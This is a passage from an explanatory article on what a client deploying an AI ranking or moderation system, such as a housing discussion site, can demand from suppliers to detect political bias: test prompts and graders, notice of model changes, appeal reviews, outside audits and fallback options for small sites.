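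Test results are easier to obtain, and federal procurement rules already let American agencies ask for some. Besides an overall score, the client needs the prompts, the grader's instructions, the results for each side and the uncertainty. Anthropic has published the prompts and grading instructions for its paired test, so a client can rerun it with another grader or add pairs about local disputes. The AFPI, an advocacy group, has called for companies to disclose the values their systems prioritise and any incidents after deployment, according to Political Bytes' *The AI you use everyday is biased* (2026).

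The contract should require notice before the supplier changes the model, its system prompt or its thresholds. For the housing site, 30 days' notice, with access to both versions, would be enough to run the matched pairs on each. The client should also be able to keep the old version if the new one fails, at least until the supplier fixes the new one.

People affected by the system need a way to contest its decisions. A resident whose post was moved down the page could ask for a review by someone who hasn't seen the model's score. The results of these reviews can help reveal bias. If reviewers overturn 40 of 100 decisions against opponents and 10 of 100 against supporters, the owner should investigate. But the appealed decisions aren't a random sample, because an organised campaign might challenge only its strongest cases while other users appeal at random. The owner should compare them with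 a random sample of decisions that nobody challenged.

Finally, the client should have the right to send in an outside auditor. The auditor would need the starting model, the system prompt, the individual labels and the rejected material, as well as the finished system, to assess the labellers' influence. The dispute over the Post's results shows why both parties also need an exact record of the model version, date, settings and every response. The supplier should be free to answer the findings but not to choose the test questions or block publication.

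A small discussion site is unlikely to get all this from a large AI company. It could choose an open model such as OLMo 3, whose developers have released training data, or hire a smaller supplier that accepts the terms. If it can do neither, it can still run its own matched-pair tests, have people from both sides check a sample each month, and keep a simpler ranking ready in case the model fails.
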